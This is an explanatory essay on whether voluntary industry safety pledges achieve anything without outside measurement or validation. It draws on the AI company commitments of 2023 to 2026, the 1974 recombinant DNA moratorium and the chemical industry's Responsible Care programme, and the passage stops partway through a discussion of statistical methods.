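# Whether voluntary industry safety commitments produce results without external measurement and validation

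## What voluntary safety commitments are and what counts as a result

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company to follow a safety practice that the law doesn't require. Companies in hazardous industries such as chemicals have made these promises for decades, and AI companies have made them since 2023, usually at government-hosted events. Often nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether it keeps its promise, and people disagree about whether such unchecked pledges change anything. They disagree partly because "it worked" can mean at least three different things.

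Suppose a company stores solvent in forty tanks beside a river and announces that it will inspect every tank once a month. Because no law requires this, the announcement is a voluntary commitment, and the company is its signatory. Other tank owners may sign too. If their trade association writes the inspection rule and polices it, that is self-regulation, in which an industry sets, and usually polices, its own rules. Self-regulation comes in degrees. American brokerage firms answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that body, while the tank owners' association has no supervisor.

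External measurement means that someone other than the company collects data on whether it keeps the commitment or on what the commitment achieves. The river authority might count inspectors' visits at the depot gate, which is a process measure because it counts what the company did (forty tanks inspected monthly for a year makes 480 inspections). Or it might count spills into the river, which is an outcome measure. Independent validation is a judgement on whether the company's claim is true, made by a party the company does not control. For example, an engineer could open the tanks, compare their condition with the inspection log, and conclude whether the 480 inspections happened. Measurement and validation can each happen without the other. The authority could sample water for years without checking whether the company kept its commitment, and an engineer could approve the log without opening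 a tank.

"Does not control" can be read in different ways. The National Law Review, a legal news site, distinguishes an evaluator whom the company hires and pays from one whom a government agency appoints, though it allows that the first can still do a meaningful review. Rivals can also check one another. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Elon Musk described a recent AI agreement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own work. A rival depot owner is outside the first owner's control, but both have an interest in the whole industry looking safe.

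### The main AI commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, includes pre-release security testing "in part by independent experts", protection for unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and public reports on what the systems can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as "an important bridge to government action".

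The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. The first sixteen signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025.

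The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Under the first, a company assesses the risks of its most advanced models, including before deployment, sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explains how it will stay below them. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot stay below them. The second outcome covers accountability inside the company, such as assigning roles and resources. The third is transparency, which requires companies to publish how they are carrying all this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess the risks,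 the adequacy of the company's policy and the company's adherence to it.

Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy that paragraph by explaining that no outsider checks anything. The stopping rule has a similar gap, because the company sets the threshold itself (with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government) and then assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. A note at the end of the text states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should do so.

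Each Seoul signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The company writes the framework and may change it, but under the Seoul text it must explain any change publicly.

The newest of the main commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team and an external auditor test those controls, and give the reports to a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms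 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, though the companies have since agreed on target dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Three meanings of "result"

In the plainest sense, a commitment produces a result when the company does what it promised. At the depot, this means the log has 480 entries for the year and each one records a real inspection. Outside researchers who give AI companies compliance scores are mostly trying to find out whether the companies kept their promises.

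AI companies have already had problems at this level. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. This could be reported partly, presumably, because the promise was made to a government body that knew whether it had received access, whereas a promise to test one's own models in-house has no such recipient.

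A promise may also be worded so loosely that it takes very little to keep. If walking past the tanks counts as inspecting them, the depot owner can hardly fail. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made roughly this objection to the Accord. She told the BBC that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to the summary of the BBC's report in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

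In a stricter sense, a pledge produces a result only if the company does more than it would have done without the pledge (the counterfactual). Suppose the depot's insurer has required monthly inspections for ten years. The owner would have carried out this year's 480 inspections anyway, so the pledge added none, even though the owner fully kept it.

Something similar may be true of parts of the AI commitments. Four days after the July 2023 announcement, the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) described one of the promised practices, red-teaming (simulating attacks and misuse to find weaknesses), as one "in which many AI companies already engage". The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments said companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in it OpenAI pointed to the framework it had adopted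 the year before. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) similarly noted of the Accord that many developers "already have internal safety teams".

The pledges may still have had an effect, because a company's behaviour before signing is only a guide to what it would have done later without a pledge. If the depot's insurer dropped its demand next year and the owner kept inspecting because of the public promise, the pledge would have started to matter without any visible change in behaviour. An AI company under pressure from rivals might also have cut back its testing if it had promised nothing. It is hard to say how often this happens, since a practice that continues looks the same whether or not the pledge is what sustains it.

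What a company would have done without a voluntary commitment also depends on the law. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of US state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. An AI company that publishes a safety plan under such a law may be keeping its Seoul promise, but it would have to publish the plan even without that promise.

Some supporters hoped for indirect effects. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said in the UK government announcement that he expected the Seoul commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the groundwork for regulation. These effects would count as results if they eventually changed company behaviour, but it would be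 difficult to trace the change back to the pledge. The public can also judge companies against a standard only if somebody provides information about what they are doing.

The result most people care about is that someone became safer. The depot's pledge can fail here too. Say the depot had six spills a year both before and after the pledge, because the solvent escapes from the hoses that fill the tanker lorries and never from the tanks. The owner has kept the promise, but the insurer would have insisted on the inspections anyway, and the river is as dirty as it was. So the pledge passes the first test and fails the other two.

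An owner can also break the pledge and still improve safety. If there were no insurer, for example, the owner might have inspected each tank four times a year before the pledge, or 160 inspections in all. After the pledge, the owner inspects the tanks in ten months out of twelve, or 400 inspections, and one of the extra inspections finds a corroded tank wall that was about to give way. This owner did more good than the one who kept the pledge, but a compliance score alone would rank this owner lower.

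Safety is also the hardest of the three to measure when the feared event is rare. An observer can count six spills a year, but the Seoul commitments concern "severe risks". Suppose a depot has a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic explosion and a pledge halves it to 1%. The chance of ten years without an explosion rises from about 82% to about 90%. Ten years without an explosion is likely with or without the pledge, so it is very weak evidence that the pledge worked. Assessors of rare dangers therefore have to rely on process measures and near misses, and they need a separate reason to think that these track the danger.

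### Selection effects

Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the counterfactual, because companies choose whether to sign. Signatories may have differed from other companies before they signed, which is called a selection effect.

Suppose five of ten depots sign an inspection pledge. The signatories average two spills each in both the year before and the year after, and the others average six in both years. The pledge has changed nothing, but the trade association compares the two groups in the second year and announces that the pledge cuts spills by two thirds. The signatories had fewer spills because the owners who signed were those with new tanks and careful managers, who had to change almost nothing to comply.

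The bias can also run the other way, because owners with bad records may sign to repair their reputations. If signatories' spills fall from eight to five while the others' stay at four, comparing the two groups afterward makes the signatories look worse by one spill, even though their spills dropped by three. The usual remedy is to subtract the change among the others from the change among signatories over the same period. This gives zero in the first case and minus three in the second.

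This remedy, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the pledge. That assumption can easily fail. An owner who signs after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without the pledge. Non-signatories may copy the signatories, which hides a real effect. Closer inspection can also find small leaks that nobody used to record, so recorded spills can rise even when the pledge is working.

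The comparison is even harder for AI. The UK government described the first sixteen Seoul signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which leaves few comparable developers outside the group. Differences between OpenAI and a small firm that never signed would mostly reflect size, money and public attention. At least one signatory also had a safety framework before Seoul, so crediting the summit with every signatory's framework would overstate its effect.

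### Two forms of the thesis

The claim that pledges need outside checks has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that a pledge achieves nothing unless outsiders measure or validate it. "Nothing" here must mean nothing beyond what would have happened without the pledge. Otherwise, every company that kept an easy promise would be a counterexample.

The strong form is so sweeping that one good case would refute it. In such a case, companies made a pledge, nobody checked, and they still did more, or caused less harm, than they would have done without the pledge. Documenting this is difficult because it takes data from outside the companies, but researchers can use records that somebody collected for another purpose. The river authority's old water samples would do, provided the depot owners did not expect anyone to match them against the list of signatories, since that expectation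 would have made the samples work as a check. Finding no effect in one programme would fit the strong form but would not establish it.

The weak form is that unchecked pledges achieve less than checked ones, and that nobody can tell how much less. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne came close to making the first claim when she warned that self-regulation could mean "only minimal safeguards", as MercoPress reported. Evidence against that claim would be that similar companies with the same pledge did equally well with and without outside checks. Ideally, the trade association would choose at random which depots the engineer visits. If owners volunteer for visits, selection effects return, because the careful ones will volunteer first.

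The second half would be wrong if companies' own reports were reliable. If engineers visited a random sample of unchecked depots unannounced and found the logs accurate, outsiders could use the logs from the other depots to count inspections. They would still need an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge to say what it had added.

The two halves are in tension. If nobody can tell how much unchecked pledges achieve, it is not obvious how anyone could know that they achieve less. The weak form holds up only if "nobody can tell" means that outsiders cannot tell at the time, pledge by pledge. Its defenders then have to generalise from programmes that researchers measured afterwards to programmes that nobody has measured, and the measured ones may not be typical. A checked pledge that failed would refute neither form, because both allow that checks may be necessary but not sufficient.

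## Why companies break promises nobody can check, and why they keep some

The claim that pledges need outside checks rests on an idea about incentives: a company that can break a promise unnoticed will often gain by doing so. How much it gains depends on four quantities, and a short inequality relates them:

p × d × L ≥ c

A company saves c by breaking a promise and loses L if a check finds the breach. If p is the chance that anyone checks and d is the chance that a check finds the breach, breaking the promise costs the company p × d × L on average. A company that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk keeps the promise when this average cost is at least c.

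Suppose a company has promised to protect the weights of its unreleased models. Proper protection would cost $20 million more than a cheaper version that looks the same from outside, and being caught using the cheaper version would cost the company $200 million in lost contracts. (These figures, and those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.) For compliance to pay, p × d must be at least 20/200, or 0.10. An auditor who visits in half of all years and catches a breach one time in five would just meet that threshold.

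Without an auditor, only leaks and accidents expose breaches. If that lowers p × d to 0.02, the average cost of a breach falls to $4 million, and the company gains $16 million by breaking its promise. Exposure would have to cost more than $1 billion for compliance to pay again.

Because p and d are multiplied, a high value of one can't make up for a near-zero value of the other. If an inspector visits the solvent depot every day but is allowed to read only the log, p is 1 and d is perhaps 0.02, which is no better than having no inspector and waiting for a leak. Loose wording in a commitment also lowers d, because even a thorough inspector will find little that counts as a breach.

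Larger losses can make up for weak checks only up to a point, because owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $500 million and p × d = 0.02, a breach can't cost them more than $10 million on average. Since no law requires the practice, L depends mostly on whether customers, investors and officials care about the breach.

The saving c can also change after the company signs. If a rival is about to release a similar product, a month of careful testing costs more than it did when the company was well ahead. If c rises from $20 million to $60 million and L stays at $200 million, the required p × d rises from 0.10 to 0.30. So a company might honestly intend to keep a promise when it signs, keep it for two years, and break it in the third.

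At the other extreme, c can be zero. The depot owner whose insurer already demands monthly inspections saves nothing by breaking the pledge, and will keep it even if p is zero. A record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence that unchecked promises change what companies do.

### Visible and hidden promises

Some promises don't need an inspector because anyone can see whether the company kept them. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by a fixed date, after which anyone could check whether they had. For a promise like this, p × d is close to 1, so a company that could save $20 million by breaking it would gain only if the public failure cost it less than about $20 million.

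By contrast, outsiders can't easily check a promise to secure a system, because well-protected and badly protected servers look alike from outside and a careful thief may leave no sign of a break-in. Promises to give access, like the one made at Bletchley Park, fall in between, because the party still waiting for access can complain.

Many commitments have a visible part and a hidden part. Outsiders can see that a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff run the tests it describes or whether a bad result would delay a release. If money is tight, the company does best to spend it on the visible part. A depot owner who has promised both an annual safety brochure and monthly inspections, but can afford only one, will print the brochure. We should therefore expect companies to keep visible promises more often than hidden ones of similar cost, and outsiders can learn little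 about a company's security from its good record on publication.

Promises not to do something are hard to check because nobody can watch a company not doing it. But sometimes a company has to reveal the breach to profit from it. For example, a company can't earn anything from selling a model it promised not to sell without customers noticing. A company that promised not to develop the model at all, however, could build it and use it internally for a long time before anybody outside found out.

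### Free riding

The compliance condition concerns what a company loses if someone exposes it for breaking a pledge. Companies also gain from signing a pledge, because customers and officials think better of those that sign. A company free rides when it gets that better reputation without keeping its promise.

Suppose a reputation for keeping safety promises is worth 30 to a company, and keeping them costs 20. If outsiders can tell which companies comply, a company that does gains 30 − 20 = 10. One that signs and does nothing gains nothing, so complying is more profitable.

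If outsiders can't tell which signatories comply, they have to treat them all alike. If they believe half comply, they value each signatory at half of 30, or 15. Each receives 15, so a complier that pays 20 loses 5, while a free rider that pays nothing gains 15.

More trust doesn't remove the incentive to free ride. If outsiders believe that 90% of signatories comply, each signatory earns 27. Complying costs 20, so a complier gains 7 while a free rider gains the full 27, and the difference is still 20. If outsiders believe that less than two thirds comply, a complier would have been better off not signing. As compliers leave or stop complying, outsiders who hear about it think less of the remaining signatories, which pushes out more compliers. This can continue until nobody values the pledge, even though many companies have signed it.

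Compliance can be worth its cost to the industry as a whole even when it isn't worth it to the company that complies. Suppose there are ten signatories, and outsiders eventually learn what share of them comply but never which ones. If one more company complies, at a cost of 20, the share rises by ten percentage points and each company's reputation rises by 3. The ten companies together gain 30, but the one that spent 20 gains only 3.

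A credible outside check would turn the complier's loss of 5 in the half-and-half case into a gain of 10, so the complier should be willing to pay up to 15 for one. The free rider would pay to avoid it. Refusing a cheap, trusted check is therefore some evidence that a company is free riding, but not proof, since a complier may also refuse to protect trade secrets.

### Signing to forestall a law

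Companies may also sign because they expect a law if they don't. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses this motive by comparing regulation to a newcomer's entry into a market. In the usual economic models, an established firm keeps a newcomer out by making entry unprofitable. Here the newcomer is the public, which has to spend time and money to organise and lobby for a law. Companies can discourage this lobbying by making people better off in advance, leaving them less to gain from a law.

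A simplified numerical example shows how this can raise welfare. Suppose a strict law on solvent depots would be worth 50 to the people who live along the river, and campaigning for it would cost them 20, for a net gain of 30. If the owners voluntarily make improvements worth 35 to the residents, a law would add only 15. That is less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents do not campaign, and they end up with 35 instead of 30. The owners are also better off if the improvements cost them less than the law would have.

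*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation helps someone and hurts no one, once the costs of influencing policy are included. It also reports evidence that US companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for that threat. This evidence is indirect, since members may also complain to companies or boycott them, but it suggests that political pressure can change what companies do before any law passes.

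I think the welfare argument is weak for unchecked pledges because it requires the residents to know what the owners did. Say the owners promise improvements worth 35 but deliver only 5. If the residents believe the promise, they still call off the campaign, and they end up with 5 when they could have had 30. An unchecked pledge can therefore leave the public worse off than no pledge, a worse result than even the strong form of the thesis predicts.

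The threat of government action also has to be real. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) analyzes agreements in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to companies that reach environmental goals. In its more general model, these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. Companies that know no tax is coming have little reason to do much. The two White House pledges on AI may differ in this respect. Officials presented the 2023 promises as a bridge to government action, while President Trump praised the 2026 Accord as self-policing.

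Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary environmental action, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and encouraging strict standards that raise rivals' costs. A company may also hope that regulators will inspect it less often. This is a problem for anyone who relies on pledges, because signing one would then make violations less likely to be detected.

### Reasons to keep an unchecked promise

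This account makes companies sound more cynical than many are. The people who run a company may believe the danger is real and want to prevent it. They always know whether they kept their word, so for them p × d is effectively 1, and L includes the shame they would feel at breaking it. A manager who would be horrified to cause an explosion doesn't need a river authority to tell them to check the tanks. If enough managers are like this, the compliance condition leaves out their main motive.

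Managers without such convictions still have to deal with their staff. If a company skips a promised test, the people who were supposed to run it will know. They can object, resign or talk to a reporter, and skilled engineers are expensive to replace. If two hundred employees can see the company breaking a promise, a p × d of 0.02 may be much too low. But employees may stay quiet because they own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements, and in a large company most see only a small part of the work.

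The threat of lawsuits can also give companies a reason to keep their promises. If a neglected safeguard leads to an injury, the victims can sue, and a judge can order the company to hand over internal messages. A public promise the company ignored would probably look terrible at trial. Losses from a major lawsuit could exceed the $1 billion in the first example, and managers can't know in advance which messages a court will read. But courts can hold a company liable only if someone can trace the harm to it, and they usually do so years later.

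Companies also suffer from one another's accidents. Chemical companies understood this when they set up Responsible Care, their joint safety programme, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In the example with ten signatories, a complier recovered only 3 of the 20 it spent, because its reputation depended on the group's average. But if a single scandal would wipe out everyone's reputation or bring in a harsh law, each company would risk its full 30 by cheating, and compliance would pay if the chance of exposure were at least two in three. In a small industry, companies can also watch each other and put pressure on the careless ones.

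Some historical evidence supports this more hopeful view. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke started with 20 leads and found six cases that seemed reasonably similar to AI development. Self-governance seemed more likely to arise when the risk was prominent, the government looked ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers (such as journals) and well-known scientists supported it. Loke cautions that the cases are few, that many come from biotechnology, and that the factors are hard to separate. The conditions also mainly concern how such efforts start, and people can start an effort without sticking to it.

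### The recombinant DNA moratorium

One of the two most successful cases in Loke's list grew out of a pause in genetic research in 1974 and 1975. It is a good test of the opposing argument, that voluntary commitments can work without outside checks, because researchers gave up work they wanted to do and nobody was assigned to check on them.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. By 1974 several groups planned to do this with DNA from viruses and animals. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) announced in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that they would put off two types of experiment, and asked scientists everywhere to join them. Only the eleven signatories, all members of a National Academy of Sciences committee on the subject, made a promise.

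The first type of experiment would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, in strains that did not already have these traits. The second type would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and colleagues worried that *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut and could spread the new genes. They were less strict about other animal DNA, saying only that scientists should not undertake such work "lightly".

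The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the potential risk. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They did not name a monitor or a penalty.

The voluntary phase lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and concluded, despite some loud objections, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for a US bioethics commission, reports that an NIH committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules on the day the meeting ended.

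#### Did it hold?

Scientists apparently did observe the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that it was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Johnson, another scientist, later recalled that work stopped in his organisation until after Asilomar. But Berg led the effort, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Cook-Deegan makes the more careful claim that there are no known violations of the voluntary phase, which is about as much as the evidence can support, since nobody inspected the laboratories.

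Still, a breach would have been fairly hard to hide. Molecular biologists talked to each other constantly, so news of a risky plan could spread before anyone carried it out. In 1971 Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students at Stanford, described a planned experiment with a monkey virus at a course in New York. Robert Pollack, an instructor there, was alarmed and phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and the group dropped the experiment. Laboratories also got plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy) from one another, and a supplier could often have guessed what the recipient planned to do with them.

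More importantly, an academic scientist gained little from a secret breach. The main reward for a successful experiment was credit for doing it first, and claiming that credit meant publishing the method. Although compliance seemed hard to check, anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to benefit much.

The other terms in the condition also favoured compliance. The saving c was small, because the delay was short, it covered only some experiments, and rivals were waiting too. L was potentially large, because a scientist caught breaking the moratorium could reasonably have feared losing the next grant. The National Library of Medicine notes that NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold its support, though it is describing the self-regulation that followed the moratorium.

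This makes it difficult to explain the scientists' compliance by conviction alone. Conviction certainly played some part. Berg had shelved his early work partly because he couldn't be sure that he and his staff were safe. Cook-Deegan thinks that scientists complied at first out of genuine concern about the hazard, and soon also because they understood that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten the research. But some people complied without believing in the hazard. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School called the dangers "imaginary". An environmental group later found that a form for his experiments was missing from NIH's files, which led to investigations and a Senate hearing. According to Cook-Deegan, he had broken neither the later guidelines nor the earlier moratorium.

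The moratorium probably changed behaviour, since several groups had been planning work with viral and other foreign DNA, but in hindsight it probably didn't make anyone safer. Berg says the overwhelming view today is that those who saw no risk were right, and that hundreds of millions of experiments have since taken place without a documented hazard to public health. Scientists had no way to know this in 1974, so it doesn't count against their decision.

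I think the case is fairly strong evidence against the strong form of the thesis, because scientists did more than they otherwise would have even though no one had been appointed to check. A defender of the strong form could reply that colleagues and journal readers checked informally. That seems to me a fair description, but a defender who offers it concedes that some pledges can work without a formal inspector.

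#### What changed when there was money to be made

Commercial interest in gene cloning predated the moratorium. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had developed a basic method of gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, read about the work in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention to the university in June 1974, the moratorium letter came out in July, and Stanford filed the application in November. This didn't break the promise, because the moratorium covered experiments, not patents. Stanford's lawyer also said that neither man would profit personally. But the application embarrassed other scientists, and Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the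 safety discussions.

In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. NIH replaced interim rules with full guidelines that summer. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director hadn't yet certified. The breach began as an honest mistake about the difference between approval and certification. But the laboratory learned on 4 February that the plasmid wasn't certified, and it kept working on the clones into March. Ullrich then destroyed them and repeated the cloning with a certified plasmid. When the laboratory's directors announced the result in May, they didn't mention the breach. It became public at the end of September, when a reporter for *Science* wrote about it.

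The episode shows how publication can fail as a safeguard. Some people later suspected that the published experiment hadn't been done as described, because the team finished it only three weeks after NIH certified the second plasmid. If they were right, the scientists took credit for forbidden work by publishing a permitted version of it. Liability sometimes exposes what other checks miss. Cook-Deegan adds that court testimony and compulsory disclosure of documents in a federal patent case in the 1990s, nearly two decades later, brought out facts that the UCSF and NIH investigations had missed.

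The guidelines applied for years and the moratorium for months, more laboratories were doing the work under the guidelines, and by 1977 reporters and activists were looking for violations. Any of these differences would produce more known breaches, even if scientists were no less honest than before, so the record doesn't show that an unpoliced promise worked better than official rules. The breach was also harmless, since the uncertified plasmid was technically safer than its replacement.

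Commercial pressure didn't always lead to cheating, either. Privately funded scientists generally followed the NIH guidelines too, though they didn't have to. Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines restricted less than natural animal DNA. This was legitimate, and arguably safer, but it also shows that a company under competitive pressure will look hard for gaps in the wording.

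The main difference between the 1974 scientists and a company today is that a company can often profit in secret. It can sell a product without publishing how it was made or which tests it skipped, whereas a scientist who wanted credit had to describe the experiment. Company pledges also tend to have no end date. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, and doubts that scientists would have accepted a permanent limit. Loke quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach now that the scientific community is larger and commercial pressures have intensified competition. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well on newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest so often complicates them.

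## Industry programmes that ran without outside checks

The scientists who paused their research in 1974 had to keep their promise for only seven months, and most of them knew each other. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a harder test because competing companies had to keep their promise for years. For about its first fifteen years in the United States, the programme required no independent audit of whether members followed its rules. But American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so researchers could later compare members with other companies, before and after the programme began.

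### How Responsible Care worked

The Canadian chemical producers' association started Responsible Care in 1985, the year after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Voluntary Codes*, describe the Canadian programme as both an elaborate environmental management system and a statement of moral obligations. Associations in dozens of other countries later adopted versions of it, some much less rigorous. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched the American version in October 1989 and required every member to take part, though a company that disliked the programme could leave the association.

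The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people living within a few miles of a plant. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

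Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. They specified procedures and staff, but not the results companies had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

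Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems, and it relied on executives not wanting to look bad in front of their peers.

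In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review. The reviewers looked at whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not audit the company, identify breaches of regulations or measure emissions, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

Members had promised to be open about their environmental and safety policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, tested this by phoning 192 members' plants and asking nine questions. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% of the plants responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about 19 of the 192 plants. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after peer review began, only 25% of plants were willing and able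 to share the information that the programme required. Plants that didn't answer may still have been safe, but most plants failed a simple test of the openness they had promised.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox carried out the first major statistical evaluation. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which larger American manufacturing plants report their annual releases of each listed chemical. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

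Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of the spill that triggers emergency action under US law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

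The scores showed a selection effect. Companies that polluted more than others in the same branch were more likely to be members in 1990, as were those in dirtier branches and those that were large or well known. King and Lenox had expected this because dirty companies had the most to learn from other members and could point to their membership as evidence of good practice after an accident or a lawsuit.

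Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of other companies. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is roughly the typical spread among similar plants. The comparison adjusted for each company's existing pollution, size, branch, focus on chemicals and name recognition among business students, but not for unrecorded differences such as the age of the equipment.

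To account for hidden differences between companies, King and Lenox also compared each company's years as a member with its years as a non-member. This removes the effect of any trait that stays the same from year to year. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, which is not very surprising because few companies joined or left after 1990, so there was little to compare. King and Lenox warned against concluding that the programme had made members worse. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than non-members.

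King and Lenox also used data from before the programme to make a difference-in-differences comparison. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2 points. When they repeated the calculation plant by plant, members' rate rose by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, but non-members' rate still rose more, by 13 to 19 points.

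King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners and neighbours turned their attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, this comparison understates the good the programme did. But non-members could have begun improving faster for many other reasons, and the data aren't sufficient to separate these explanations.

#### A second attempt to remove selection effects

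Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that selection could have biased King and Lenox's main result in either direction, depending on whether the companies that joined were struggling to cut pollution or were about to cut it anyway.

They dealt with this by using instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other influence on pollution at the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. It has to spend the money anyway, so joining Responsible Care now costs it less. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Researchers can therefore learn about the programme's effect from plants like the one in Louisiana.

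Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Companies that had joined for its lobbying and other services were automatically enrolled in the safety programme in 1989.

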